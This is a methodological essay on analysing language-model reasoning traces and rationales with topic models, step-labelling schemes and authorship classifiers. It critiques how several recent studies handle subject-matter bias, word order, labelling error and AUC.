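The draws in steps 1 and 2 come from Dirichlet distributions, which generate sets of proportions that add up to 1. Nobody writes like this, but the assumption gives a simple formula for the probability of word w in text d:

p(w|d) = Σₖ p(w|k) p(k|d),

where p(w|k) is the word's probability in topic k and p(k|d) is the topic's proportion in the text. The following numbers are invented.

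| Word | Topic 1 ("algebra") | Topic 2 ("geometry") | Text with 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.0286 |
| angle | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.0157 |
| check | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

For "angle", the sum is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.050 = 0.0157, or about 16 occurrences per 1,000 words.

The researcher has only the texts, so a program searches for topics and proportions that make the observed words probable. One common method, Gibbs sampling, assigns each word occurrence to a random topic and then reassigns the occurrences one at a time. Each reassignment favours topics that are already common in that text and topics in which that word is already common. With the numbers above, an "angle" in this text would have a 96% probability (0.0150/0.0157) of going to topic 2. After many rounds, words that tend to occur in the same texts share a topic. The program outputs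 a numbered list of topics, and the researcher gives them names like "algebra".

The word "check" has the same probability in both topics, so it doesn't help estimate a text's topic proportions. Many words that matter in a study of reasoning are like this, because models check, compare and start again in every subject. LDA can spread such words over all its topics and fit the texts almost as well.

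### BERTopic

LDA has little to work with when texts are short. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, analysed requested rationales of 200 to 2,000 characters from language models that played the part of consumers. For this reason they used BERTopic, which Grootendorst published in 2022. It has four steps:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding. Texts that describe a logo as "circular", "curved" or "smoothly contoured" get similar embeddings although they share no keyword.
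2. An algorithm called UMAP reduces each embedding to far fewer numbers, while keeping similar texts close together.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for regions where many texts lie close together. Each dense region becomes a topic, and texts in sparse regions become outliers without a topic.
4. The program pools the texts of each cluster and picks out keywords for it.

HDBSCAN measures distance in a way that stops stray texts from linking two clusters. It defines the distance between two texts as the largest of the ordinary distance between them and each text's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 5, two texts that are 0.1 apart count as at least 0.8 apart if the fifth-nearest neighbour of one is 0.8 away from it.

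The keywords come from a variant of TF-IDF. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, give the formula, which amounts to

score = f × ln(1 + A/n),

where f is the word's share of the cluster's text, n is its count in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

Suppose there are five clusters of 10,000 words each, all about logos. "Softness" occurs 100 times in one cluster and 20 times in the other four combined, so its score in the first cluster is 0.01 × ln(1 + 10,000/120) = 0.044. "Logo" occurs 200 times in every cluster and scores 0.02 × ln(1 + 10,000/1,000) = 0.048. "Logo" therefore ranks above "softness" even though it does not distinguish the clusters. Ordinary TF-IDF would give "logo" a score of zero because every cluster uses it, but this variant gives a positive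 score to any word that occurs in the cluster.

Words from the prompt can easily end up among a topic's keywords. Tsai and Lai print the keywords of one topic from an experiment on brand authenticity, which begin with "context", "professional", "credibility" and "logo". Every rationale in that experiment is about a logo, and the simulated consumers had just rated how "credible" the brand was.

Unlike LDA, BERTopic in its standard form assigns each text to a single topic or none. This works for a short rationale that gives one reason, but it works poorly for a reasoning trace, which may set up an equation, guess a solution and then check it. Many embedding models also cut off most of a long text. Bhandarkar and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default drops everything after the first 256 tokens. The topic of a 15,000-token trace would therefore depend on its first 1.7%, where models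 typically restate the problem.

### Why topics tend to follow subject matter

Suppose models A and B solve the same algebra and geometry problems. A tries out numbers until something fits, while B derives a general formula. Anyone who read a few traces would notice the difference. The table gives invented word rates per 1,000 words for each model on each subject. All other words are equally common in the four groups.

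| Traces | "Factor", "root" etc. | "Angle", "radius" etc. | "Try", "test" etc. | "Hence", "general" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, algebra | 100 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| A, geometry | 5 | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| B, algebra | 100 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| B, geometry | 5 | 100 | 3 | 12 |

A program that may sort these traces into two topics will choose the division that makes the words most probable. Compared with using a single topic, sorting by subject raises the log-probability of a 1,000-word stretch by 100 × ln(100/52.5) + 5 × ln(5/52.5), or about 53, where 52.5 is the average rate of the subject words. Sorting by method raises it by 12 × ln(12/7.5) + 3 × ln(3/7.5), or about 2.9. The gain from sorting by subject is about 18 times as large because mathematical texts contain more subject words than method words.

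Both models then have half their traces in the algebra topic and half in the geometry topic. A researcher who compared these shares would conclude that A and B reason alike. If A had received more algebra problems, the researcher would find a difference, but it would reflect the mix of problems rather than how the models reason.

Adding topics does not necessarily help. Real algebra problems cover quadratics, sequences, inequalities and other subjects, each with its own vocabulary, so a third or fourth topic will probably reflect differences between these subjects before it separates trying from deriving.

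Embeddings have a similar bias. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) asked people to retell the story of Cinderella. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (the maximum is 1), although they come from different parts of the story. The similarity between "Cinderella wears a ballgown" and "A carriage made of food" is only about 0.25, even though they describe neighbouring events. The embedding reflects who and what a sentence is about more than its place in the plot. In a reasoning trace, a sentence that checks the area of a triangle may likewise be closer to one that calculates that area than to one that checks the root of an equation.

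When Bhandarkar and colleagues applied BERTopic to conversations between users and chatbots, nearly all of their 29 topics were subjects, such as cooking, astronomy, SQL databases and HTML forms. This is to be expected, because the users could ask about anything. The study is also a weak source, because its stated collection period is April to August 2023, but one of the most frequent models in its data is GPT-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released that November.

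### Reducing the influence of the subject

The most thorough remedy is to fit the topic model to many answers to one problem, which holds the task fixed. Foster's study of mixed strategies has this kind of data, with 40 replies from each open-weight model to every version of the prompt. All replies to one version are about the same game and prizes, so topics are more likely to separate the arguments. The drawback is that each fit produces its own topics. Topic 3 for one problem is unrelated to topic 3 for another, so the researcher has to match topics by hand before averaging results across problems.

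The alternative is to fit one topic model to all problems and compare topic shares within each problem, as with word rates. This stops a different mix of problems from looking like a difference between language models. The comparison still can't detect a difference that the topics don't capture, so in the invented example every within-problem difference would be zero.

Removing prompt words helps with LDA, which works directly on the words. With BERTopic, the effect depends on when the researcher removes them. Bhandarkar and colleagues filtered out common words only in the keyword step, which comes after the clustering and so can't change which texts are grouped together. Removing words before the embedding step changes the clusters, but it can also remove meaning from the text. Nour and colleagues kept even function words, which make up about half the words in their data. Without them, a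 sentence in which Cinderella looks for a slipper can become identical to one in which she looks at it.

A gentler option is to average the embeddings of all texts about one problem and subtract that average from each embedding. The result shows how each text differs from other texts about the same problem.

Finally, a researcher can cut the traces into short segments and fit the topics to those. Nour and colleagues cut the Cinderella narratives into a median of 16 segments, with a median of 13 words per segment. A segment such as "let me try n = 3" contains little besides the method, so it may join similar segments from other problems, but segments about particular angles or equations will still cluster by subject. Long traces supply more segments, so a model that writes five times as much has five times the influence on the topics. Drawing the same number of segments from each trace would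 prevent this. Segments from one trace are not independent, so any interval should still come from resampling whole problems.

### The rationales of simulated consumers

Tsai and Lai kept the task nearly fixed. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, simulate consumers in six marketing experiments that other researchers had run with people. Each simulated consumer saw a picture, rated the product or brand, and then wrote a rationale for each rating. Tsai and Lai typically found two to ten topics in each experimental condition.

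One experiment used an advertisement for a sofa with either a round or an angular logo. People find the sofa with the round logo more comfortable because the round shape makes them think of softness. GPT-5.4-mini also rated that sofa more comfortable (5.31 against 5.00 on a nine-point scale), and its rationales discuss softness. GPT-4o-mini rated the sofa with the angular logo more comfortable (6.83 against 6.51), and its rationales attribute comfort to "support". Both models saw the same sofa and answered the same questions, so subject matter cannot explain the difference.

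The ratings support the topics here. In GPT-5.4-mini's answers, a statistical analysis attributed part of the logo's effect on comfort to the softness ratings. GPT-4o-mini's softness ratings did not depend on the logo. This agreement between ratings and topics is better evidence than keywords alone, but the models wrote the rationales after the ratings, so the rationales cannot have produced the ratings. Tsai and Lai treat the rationales as "observable artifacts" and not as the models' actual thinking.

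Tsai and Lai are less careful with another experiment. People consider a logo more authentic if it describes the product, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no such effect. Its rationales were about general design quality, which they say "explains the null result". But the model wrote the rationales after giving its ratings, so they may fit the result without explaining it.

Tsai and Lai also measured how often the topics mention the psychological link that the original experiment found in people, such as softness. For five such links, they took the keywords of the three largest topics, merged words with the same root, and calculated the share that referred to the link. They then repeated the experiments with the original study's abstract in the prompt, and again with its results section.

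| Model and input format | Neither in the prompt | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain text | 15.0% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, JSON | 14.7% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain text | 13.2% | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, JSON | 12.4% | 16.0% | 19.6% |

The shares rose for GPT-5.4-mini, but the abstracts and results sections in its prompt mention the link, so repeating the prompt would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini's shares did not rise when it received the same material, which shows that models don't automatically repeat it. The keywords cannot show whether GPT-5.4-mini repeated the link or applied it.

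Some of these words also come from the questionnaire. The simulated consumers rated the softness of the cushions before they rated comfort, and the comfort scale includes the word "cushiony". Tsai and Lai count "cushioned" as a synonym of softness, so a rationale that only repeats the scale's wording could add to the share.

These percentages are shares of keywords, not of rationales. A topic with five texts can contribute as many keywords as one with twenty. The 12.4% is the average of five fractions that range from 0 out of 54 to 7 out of 29. Two more matching keywords in the list of 29 would raise that fraction by 7 percentage points and the average by 1.4.

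As a stricter test, Tsai and Lai counted how many of the five links each model reproduced. GPT-5.4-mini reproduced at most one when the prompt included neither the abstract nor the results section, two with the abstract and three with the results section. But a link counted as reproduced only if it appeared among the topic keywords, so this count partly measures the same thing as the keyword shares.

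### Generic topics and the events of a story

In a study of human rather than language model thinking, Nour and colleagues compared generic topics with concepts made for the task. Their 1,100 participants typed the story of Cinderella and descriptions of people's daily routines. They could see only the word they were typing, which makes the task a little more like speaking.

To get task-specific concepts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini list the main events of the story ten times and merged the lists into eight events, such as the loss of the slipper. They did the same for the daily routine, which gave eleven events. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each segment of the participants' accounts with an event, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict these labels from the embeddings. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

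The researchers also ran BERTopic with various settings, which produced 45 sets of topics. They judged each set by how well it captured the sequence of steps the accounts shared. For each account, they recorded which topic followed which, and compared this pattern with the average pattern in everyone else's accounts. If the topics correspond to the steps of the story, most people should move through them in a similar order.

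On average, the BERTopic sets scored lower than the events. Sets that more closely resembled the events scored better, and they also better predicted eccentricity, a personality trait that participants had reported in questionnaires. Nour and colleagues conclude that BERTopic can find a meaningful structure but is "highly brittle to hyperparameter choices" (hyperparameters are settings the analyst picks).

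The comparison favours the events because it sets the average of 45 BERTopic runs, some of them presumably poor, against one carefully built scheme. The events could also be listed in advance because the plot of Cinderella is well known, but nobody can do that for the steps a model will take on an unfamiliar problem. Nour and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a known structure, and suggest combining it with topic models where the structure is unclear.

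Their embeddings were also sensitive to small changes in the text. Putting "In the story of Cinderella:" before each segment brought the similarities between segments closer to those based on events. A longer introduction that mentioned princes, balls and glass slippers worked less well. Adding the text of the problem to each segment of a reasoning trace could similarly change the measured similarities.

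The use of evidence from outside the words transfers best to reasoning text. Participants paused longer before a segment whose events were very different from those of the previous one, even when the researchers controlled for the distance between the raw embeddings. For a language model, the outside evidence could be its recorded action or whether its answer was correct.

### Choices that change the topics

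With LDA, the researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance. BERTopic determines the number itself, but the minimum cluster size limits how many topics it can find. The sofa experiment had 35 simulated consumers per logo and required at least five texts per topic, so the rationales for one rating could form at most seven topics per logo. Bhandarkar and colleagues aimed for 30 topics, adjusted the settings and judged the results by eye.

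Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026), in *In your own words*, used a different technique to find themes in 1,004 people's descriptions of their race, gender and sexual orientation. They chose 32 themes for each of the three, because 64 revealed some new patterns but also many duplicates. They then dropped themes they could not interpret or that reflected minor details of writing, such as very short answers. That makes sense for a survey, but in a study of reasoning text it could remove the habits that distinguish two models. Wang and colleagues also tried LDA, BERTopic and TopicGPT, which tended to produce themes that were too broad, too rare or specific to one identity category, another case of topics following the subject.

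With several methods and several topic numbers to choose from, a researcher has many chances to find a difference between two language models. Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, tested LDA, BERTopic and a newer method, FASTopic, with different numbers of topics before they compared posts on Truth Social and Reddit. This order matters because if a researcher compares the groups under every setting and then picks one, the difference may result from that choice.

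A second run on the same corpus can also produce different topics, because Gibbs sampling starts from random assignments and UMAP uses random numbers. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, makes a run repeatable but no more trustworthy. It is better to fit the model with perhaps 20 seeds and see how often the conclusion holds. The finding is stable if A has more texts than B in a "checking" topic in 19 of the runs, but it depends on the seed if half the runs produce no such topic.

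BERTopic's outliers, the texts that HDBSCAN doesn't assign to any topic, are easy to overlook. Bhandarkar and colleagues left about 24,000 outlier prompts out of their main analysis, so their finding that the ten largest topics cover over 78.3% of interactions applies only to prompts that had a topic. Leaving out outliers can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each contribute 1,000 segments. A has 100 outliers and 180 segments in a checking topic, while B has 500 outliers and 100 segments in that topic. The topic's share is 20% for both models if outliers are excluded, but 18% for A and 10% for B if they are included. Both sets of shares belong in the results, together with the number of outliers per model.

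Labels can add a meaning that the topic does not have. Tsai and Lai gave GPT-4o-mini the three most representative texts of each topic and asked it for a name and a one-sentence description. Three texts may be a small part of a topic, and GPT-4o-mini had also written some of the rationales. The instructions included a sample description in which overly minimal logos raise concerns about authenticity. For the topic with the keywords "context" and "credibility", GPT-4o-mini wrote that a lack of "additional context or branding elements" affects credibility. This may be accurate, but it closely resembles the sample. Repeating the labelling with a different sample, or none, would show how much the sample influences the descriptions.

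A language model can also decide which texts contain a theme. Wang, Saperstein and Pierson compared such decisions with those of human annotators for 24 themes, with 100 responses per theme. The median kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. This is substantial agreement, but half the themes had a kappa no higher than that, so a researcher needs the kappa for the specific theme being studied.

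### Word intrusion and coherence scores

Topic models always return topics, whether or not these mean anything. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a test of whether people can make sense of a topic. Participants saw six words and picked the one that didn't belong. Five were among the topic's most probable words, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the list "angle, radius, circle, inflation, triangle, tangent", nearly everyone would pick "inflation". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and about one in six will be right.

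Before a study by Chang and colleagues, researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of new texts. The study found that models with better predictions could have topics that made less sense to people. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model's topics stand for recognisable concepts.

Since tests with people are slow, many researchers use coherence scores instead. These measure how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference corpus. A common version, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

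NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is the probability that both words occur in the same text or stretch of text. If two words each occur in 10% of texts and both occur in 5%, the score is ln(5)/−ln(0.05) = 0.54. If they occur independently, it is 0.

*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) found that automatic scores agreed well with human judgments in ranking whole topic models, but less well in ranking single topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle et al., 2021) compared older and newer topic models and found that coherence scores showed one model to be better in cases where human ratings showed no winner. A small advantage in coherence is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model.

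For reasoning text, choosing the topic model with the highest coherence may also favour topics about geometry over topics about method. Method words like "try" and "check" occur in most traces. If each occurs in 90% of them, independently of the other, both occur in 81% and their NPMI over whole traces is 0. Subject words such as "angle" and "radius" score much higher because they are concentrated in the same problems.

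Word intrusion has the same limitation, since a list of geometry terms would pass easily. A variant that uses segments instead of words would be more informative. The researcher shows readers four segments about the same problem, three from one topic and one from another, and asks in which one the model is doing something different. All four share a subject, so if readers find the odd one out much more often than one time in four, the topics capture something besides subject matter.

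## Order and other structure that word counts discard

Here are two invented traces. Each finds the positive solution of x² − x − 6 = 0.

1. "Try x = 3. Check: 9 − 3 − 6 = 0. That works. The answer is 3."
2. "The answer is 3. Try x = 3. Check: 9 − 3 − 6 = 0. That works."

In the first trace, the model checks a candidate before it answers, so a failed check would probably have led to a different answer. In the second, the model starts checking only after it has answered. Both traces contain the same words, so their word rates, dictionary scores and LDA topics are identical. BERTopic's embeddings take some account of word order, but BERTopic then assigns the whole trace to one topic. Counting pairs of neighbouring words barely distinguishes the traces, because only the pairs across sentence boundaries differ.

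Besides order, a bag of words loses scope, reference and dependence. In each row of the table, the two versions use the same words.

| What gets lost | One version | The same words rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (what "not" applies to) | "I checked the sum but not the product." | "I checked the product but not the sum." |
| Reference (what "that last figure" is) | "The formula gives 12. The table gives 15. That last figure is wrong." | "The table gives 15. The formula gives 12. That last figure is wrong." |
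| Dependence (which step supports which) | "The triangle has a right angle because 9 + 16 = 25." | "9 + 16 = 25 because the triangle has a right angle." |

Researchers recover some of this information by labeling each step of a trace, for instance as a plan or a check, and studying how often the labels occur and in what order. The labels can come from the openings of sentences, a theory of human problem solving, or a direct comparison of two models.

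### Labels from the first words of a sentence

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the first three words of every sentence.
2. Keep an opening only if it occurs in at least 100 traces and three of the tests, and if its words are among the 2,000 most frequent in the corpus. This removes phrases like "the double bond" and leaves 5,464 openings.
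3. Turn each opening into an embedding, and sort the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters.
4. Cut each trace into spans that run from one of these openings to the next, and label each span with the cluster of its opening.

The result is seven clusters, which Lee and colleagues call operators.

| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
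| Grounding | "I need to", "the question is" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
| Hypothesising | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" |

The number seven is tentative. Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven clusters and chose seven because Claude Sonnet 4.6's independent labels for the spans agreed best with the clustering at that number. Kappa was 0.693 for seven clusters and 0.648 for nine, a difference within sampling error if Claude labelled 50 spans per cluster, as in a later check. Other methods give other numbers. *TRACES* (2026) has 13 or 14 types of step, which its authors produced by manually merging labels proposed by a language model. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses six levels from education research, such as remembering,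 applying and evaluating.

Three LLM judges also labelled 350 spans and agreed with the clustering on 70% to 76% of them, compared with 14% for guessing. But the judges knew each operator's typical opening phrases, and the spans begin with such phrases. Their agreement therefore shows that the operator names suit the phrases, but it is weak evidence that the model is performing the named operations.

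ReasonOps keeps the order of the reasoning steps, but it can still label a sentence as performing a step that the sentence only mentions. Once the clusters exist, it labels a span by looking up the span's opening, so it is in effect a keyword dictionary for the beginnings of sentences. In a sample trace, R1-Distill-Llama-70B looks for the integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0. ReasonOps labels the sentence that begins "Okay, so I need to solve this equation" as Inferring, although it restates the task. It labels "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" as Qualifying, although that sentence states a definite conclusion.

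### Labels from a theory of problem solving

In 1985, Alan Schoenfeld published a theory of mathematical problem solving based on hundreds of hours of videotape of people thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes, such as planning and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies these episodes to language models and adds one for giving the answer, in a method called ThinkARM. GPT-5 labelled by episode 410,991 sentences that 15 models had written in response to 100 olympiad-level problems.

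To check the labels, people annotated the responses to nine of the problems. GPT-5 chose the same label for 86.3% of the sentences. The paper gives the size of this set as 7,067 sentences, but the counts in its table of errors add up to 7,799. The last column below, calculated from that table, is the share of each episode's sentences that GPT-5 labelled correctly.

| Episode | What the sentence does | Labelled correctly |
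|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem | 90% |
| Analyze | Draws definite inferences, without calculating | 73% |
| Plan | Announces the next step | 75% |
| Implement | Carries out a calculation or construction | 95% |
| Explore | Tries out an idea without committing to it | 91% |
| Verify | Judges a result or method | 87% |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation, as in "Hmm" | 72% |
| Answer | States the answer to the problem | 97% |

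GPT-5 had the problem and the preceding sentences as input, so it could use context that a dictionary lacks. For example, the annotation guide lists "Wait" as a cue for Monitor but assigns "Wait, the problem says..." to an episode that fits its content, such as Read. ReasonOps would very likely label both as Backtracking.

Labeling errors compound when a researcher studies transitions between episodes, because both labels have to be right. If GPT-5's errors are independent, it labels both episodes correctly in about 66% (0.91 × 0.72) of true transitions from Explore to Monitor.

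### Labels from a comparison of two models

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) derive their labels from the traces instead of fixing them in advance. They give Llama-3.3-70B two traces for the same question, one from each of two models, and ask how the reasoning differs. The models have neutral codenames so that Llama can't rely on prior information about them. Llama then checks further traces for the features it described, and a simple classifier is trained to predict from these features which model wrote a trace. Whenever the classifier gets a pair wrong, Llama reads that pair and proposes additional features. The process normally ends after 20 rounds in a row without a new feature.

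In one version, the classifier uses only whether each feature occurs in a trace. In the other, which Chen and colleagues call a "bag of reasoning", Llama labels every sentence in context and the classifier receives the label counts. These counts discard the order of the sentences, so the two solutions of x² − x − 6 = 0 would still look the same to the classifier.

The features are fairly stable across random seeds. Five runs on the same two models and one coding test produced 93 features, which fell into 17 groups, and most of the groups appeared in at least four runs. But the process stops once it can tell the models apart, so it may miss other differences between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not study how much the results depend on the choice of Llama.

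### Differences between models

The table shows how the text of six of ThinkARM's systems divides between four of the episodes, in percent of tokens.

| Model | Text analysed | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trace and answer | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Trace and answer | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Trace and answer | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
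| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Answer | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | Answer | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini | Answer | 31.9 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The two Qwen3-32B rows are the cleanest comparison because they come from one model. It writes far more exploration and checking with reasoning on than with it off. Premise 1 fails for o3-mini because only its final answer was available, so it seems to explore as little as a model that does not reason.

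R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on R1's traces, and its profile is close to R1's even though it has 1.5 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the structure of reasoning as well as the answers. The result also suggests that the profile is a poor measure of ability, because a small model can copy the proportions of a larger model's text, much as models pick up the word "wait".

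The profile also depends on the task. On the olympiad problems, R1 and Qwen3-32B (with reasoning on) spend almost the same share of their text on Verify, but on 50 grade-school problems the shares are 8.2% for R1 and 55.9% for Qwen. A researcher who had only the grade-school problems would describe Qwen as a far more careful checker than R1.

Li and colleagues looked for sequences of episodes that distinguish reasoning models from others, and Explore followed by Monitor ranked first. But they recorded only whether a sequence occurs anywhere in a response, and longer responses are more likely to contain any given sequence. The reasoning models' responses averaged about 9,000 to 13,000 tokens, compared with 700 to 2,600 for the non-reasoning models, so it would be fairer to compare rates per 100 transitions.

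Lee and colleagues found all seven operators in all 12 models and take this as evidence of a common vocabulary of reasoning. But the operators are clusters that divide up 5,464 common English openings, so nearly any long English trace will contain all seven.

Lee and colleagues also found that Moonshot's Kimi models use a lot of Constraining, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-Mini use a lot of Grounding. Pronouns may partly explain this difference, since "we need to" belongs to Constraining and "I need to" to Grounding. Lee and colleagues treat Claude's thinking text as raw, but Claude 4 models return a summary, so the phrasing may come from the summariser.

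The order of operators adds information to the counts of "wait". Backtracking is nearly always a single span, and Initiating most often follows it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,294 cases of Backtracking on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The model only rechecked one calculation, fact or claim in 85.4% of cases, reopened part of the problem in 12.8%, and gave up its approach for another in 1.6%. Lee and colleagues do not report comparing these judgments with human ones. If these judgments are roughly right, a high rate of revision markers is weak evidence that a model changes its strategy often.

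Chen and colleagues found the most concrete differences between models. On mathematics problems, Seed-Coder-8B, a model whose reasoning training used only code, wrote a Python function and worked through its execution by hand in 20% of cases. Qwen3-8B used code in 2% of cases, and only to read diagrams that the problem described in code. On a test of understanding Python programs, Qwen3-14B spent more steps running through example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more on what the parameters contribute to the output. Both got about 98% right, so accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

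### Recognising which model wrote a trace

If models differ this much, a classifier should be able to tell which one wrote a trace. Lee and colleagues trained one, and it picked the right one of the 12 models for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Its macro-AUC was 0.987.

The classifier scores each trace for how likely each model is to have written it. The AUC (area under the curve) for DeepSeek-R1, for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen trace by R1 has a higher R1 score than a randomly chosen trace by another model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The macro-AUC is the average of the AUCs for all 12 models.

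An AUC close to 1 still leaves room for many errors, because 11 of the 12 models are not R1. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the AUC can be converted into the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC) = √2 × 2.23 = 3.15.

Suppose each model wrote 100 traces. A cut-off that correctly attributes 90 of R1's traces to R1 would also misattribute to it about 34 of the 1,100 traces by other models, so 27% of the traces attributed to R1 would come from other models.

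The classifier uses two sets of features. The first has 117 structural features, such as how often each operator occurs, where in the trace it occurs and which operator follows it. The second has 8,000 TF-IDF weights for words in the openings. Lee and colleagues do not report how well either set alone identifies models, so the paper does not show how much of the 0.987 comes from structure and how much from phrasing.

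In another of their results, a model given only the sequence of operators predicted whether an answer was correct as well as a classifier that also had the phrases. This doesn't carry over to identifying which language model wrote a solution, because a phrase that one model favours can be a good sign of that model even if it appears equally often in its right and wrong solutions.

Even the structural features depend on phrasing. If one model writes "hmm" where another writes "wait", the first model's span is labeled Qualifying and the second's Backtracking, which also changes their transition frequencies. One of the 117 features is the number of spans in the trace, which reflects how much a model writes.

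The classifier's mistakes also suggest that it relies on habits the models learned from their training text. It attributed 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 29% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces to R1-Distill-Llama-70B. These models have different base models, Llama and Qwen, but DeepSeek trained both on traces by R1.

A program can recognise which model wrote a trace without finding a distinct way of analysing problems, because AUC depends on how consistently the models differ, whether or not the difference matters. Suppose models A and B carry out identical checks, but A always introduces them with "wait" and B with "hold on". If every trace contains a check, that phrase alone gives an AUC of 1. Seed-Coder's habit of solving mathematics problems in Python is a real difference in method, but it occurs in only 20% of Seed-Coder's traces. Code-based reasoning occurs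 in 2% of Qwen's, so the presence of code gives an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.02)/2 = 0.59.

The labels in Chen and colleagues' study describe behaviour, so they are less exposed to this problem. The labels distinguished Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B with 80% to 93% accuracy (chance is 50%), and accuracy fell as the models compared became closer in size. But some of the behaviours have little to do with solving the task. On one test of code understanding, the most striking habit of Phi-4-reasoning-plus was repeatedly checking that its answer had the required format. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned this because training rewards only answers that a program can extract. The habit helps to distinguish that model from AceReason-Nemotron-14B with 99% accuracy, although both get about 84% of the answers right.

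To separate phrasing from analysis, a researcher could have one language model rewrite every trace sentence by sentence in the same plain style, then retrain the classifier. If the classifier still recognised the authors, wording would be a less likely explanation for its success. The researcher would have to check that the rewriting kept every step.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

Lee and colleagues class four of their operators (Initiating, Inferring, Constraining and Grounding) as committal and the other three as reflective. On easy problems, which more than two-thirds of the models solved, the committal share exceeded the reflective share by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and by 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, which fewer than a third solved, it was higher by 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, and these two figures are not significantly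 different.

They conclude that reflection harms performance on easy problems. The comparison can't show this, because a model that has trouble with an easy problem will probably reflect more and fail more often. Weaker models also account for more of the failures on easy problems, so the correct and incorrect traces come from different mixes of models.

The same doubt applies to their predictions of correctness. Here the AUC is the probability that a correct trace scores higher than an incorrect one for the same problem. Comparing traces within a problem removes the effect of difficulty.

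| Information used | AUC within problems |
|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.507 |
| The model's own judgment of its reasoning | 0.512 |
| Number of spans that begin with "wait" | 0.600 |
| Sequence of operators | 0.701 |
| Operator statistics and phrases | 0.701 |

The sequence of operators clearly performs better than the count of "wait". Some of the gain may come from using seven labels instead of one, but Lee and colleagues report no result for the frequencies of the seven operators alone. More seriously, the traces for each problem come from all 12 models, with up to five attempts per model. A classifier could rank a strong model's traces above a weak model's by recognising the model, without detecting anything about the quality of a particular attempt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that operator frequencies partly capture model-specific patterns. Comparing only attempts by the same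 model at the same problem would remove this effect.

The correctness labels may also contain errors. The sample trace about integer roots is labeled incorrect, but its printed conclusion, 1 and −2, is right. Either the final answer differed from that conclusion, or the grader rejected a correct answer.

Li and colleagues fitted a regression to 500 responses from five open reasoning models to predict whether an answer is correct from the share of each episode, the number of each type of transition and the length of the text. They standardised the features, so a coefficient of 0.41 means that raising a feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.41, or about 1.5, if the other features stay the same.

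| Feature | Coefficient | Factor for the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Explore, then Monitor | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Explore, then Analyze | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Share of Verify | +0.21 | 1.23 |
| Explore, then Answer | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Explore, then Verify | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of Explore | −0.54 | 0.58 |

Exploration in general is associated with wrong answers, but exploration followed by a pause or new analysis is associated with right ones. Counting the labels without their order would miss this difference. Li and colleagues suggest that a model does better if it thinks again after a tentative idea than if it checks the idea or answers immediately.

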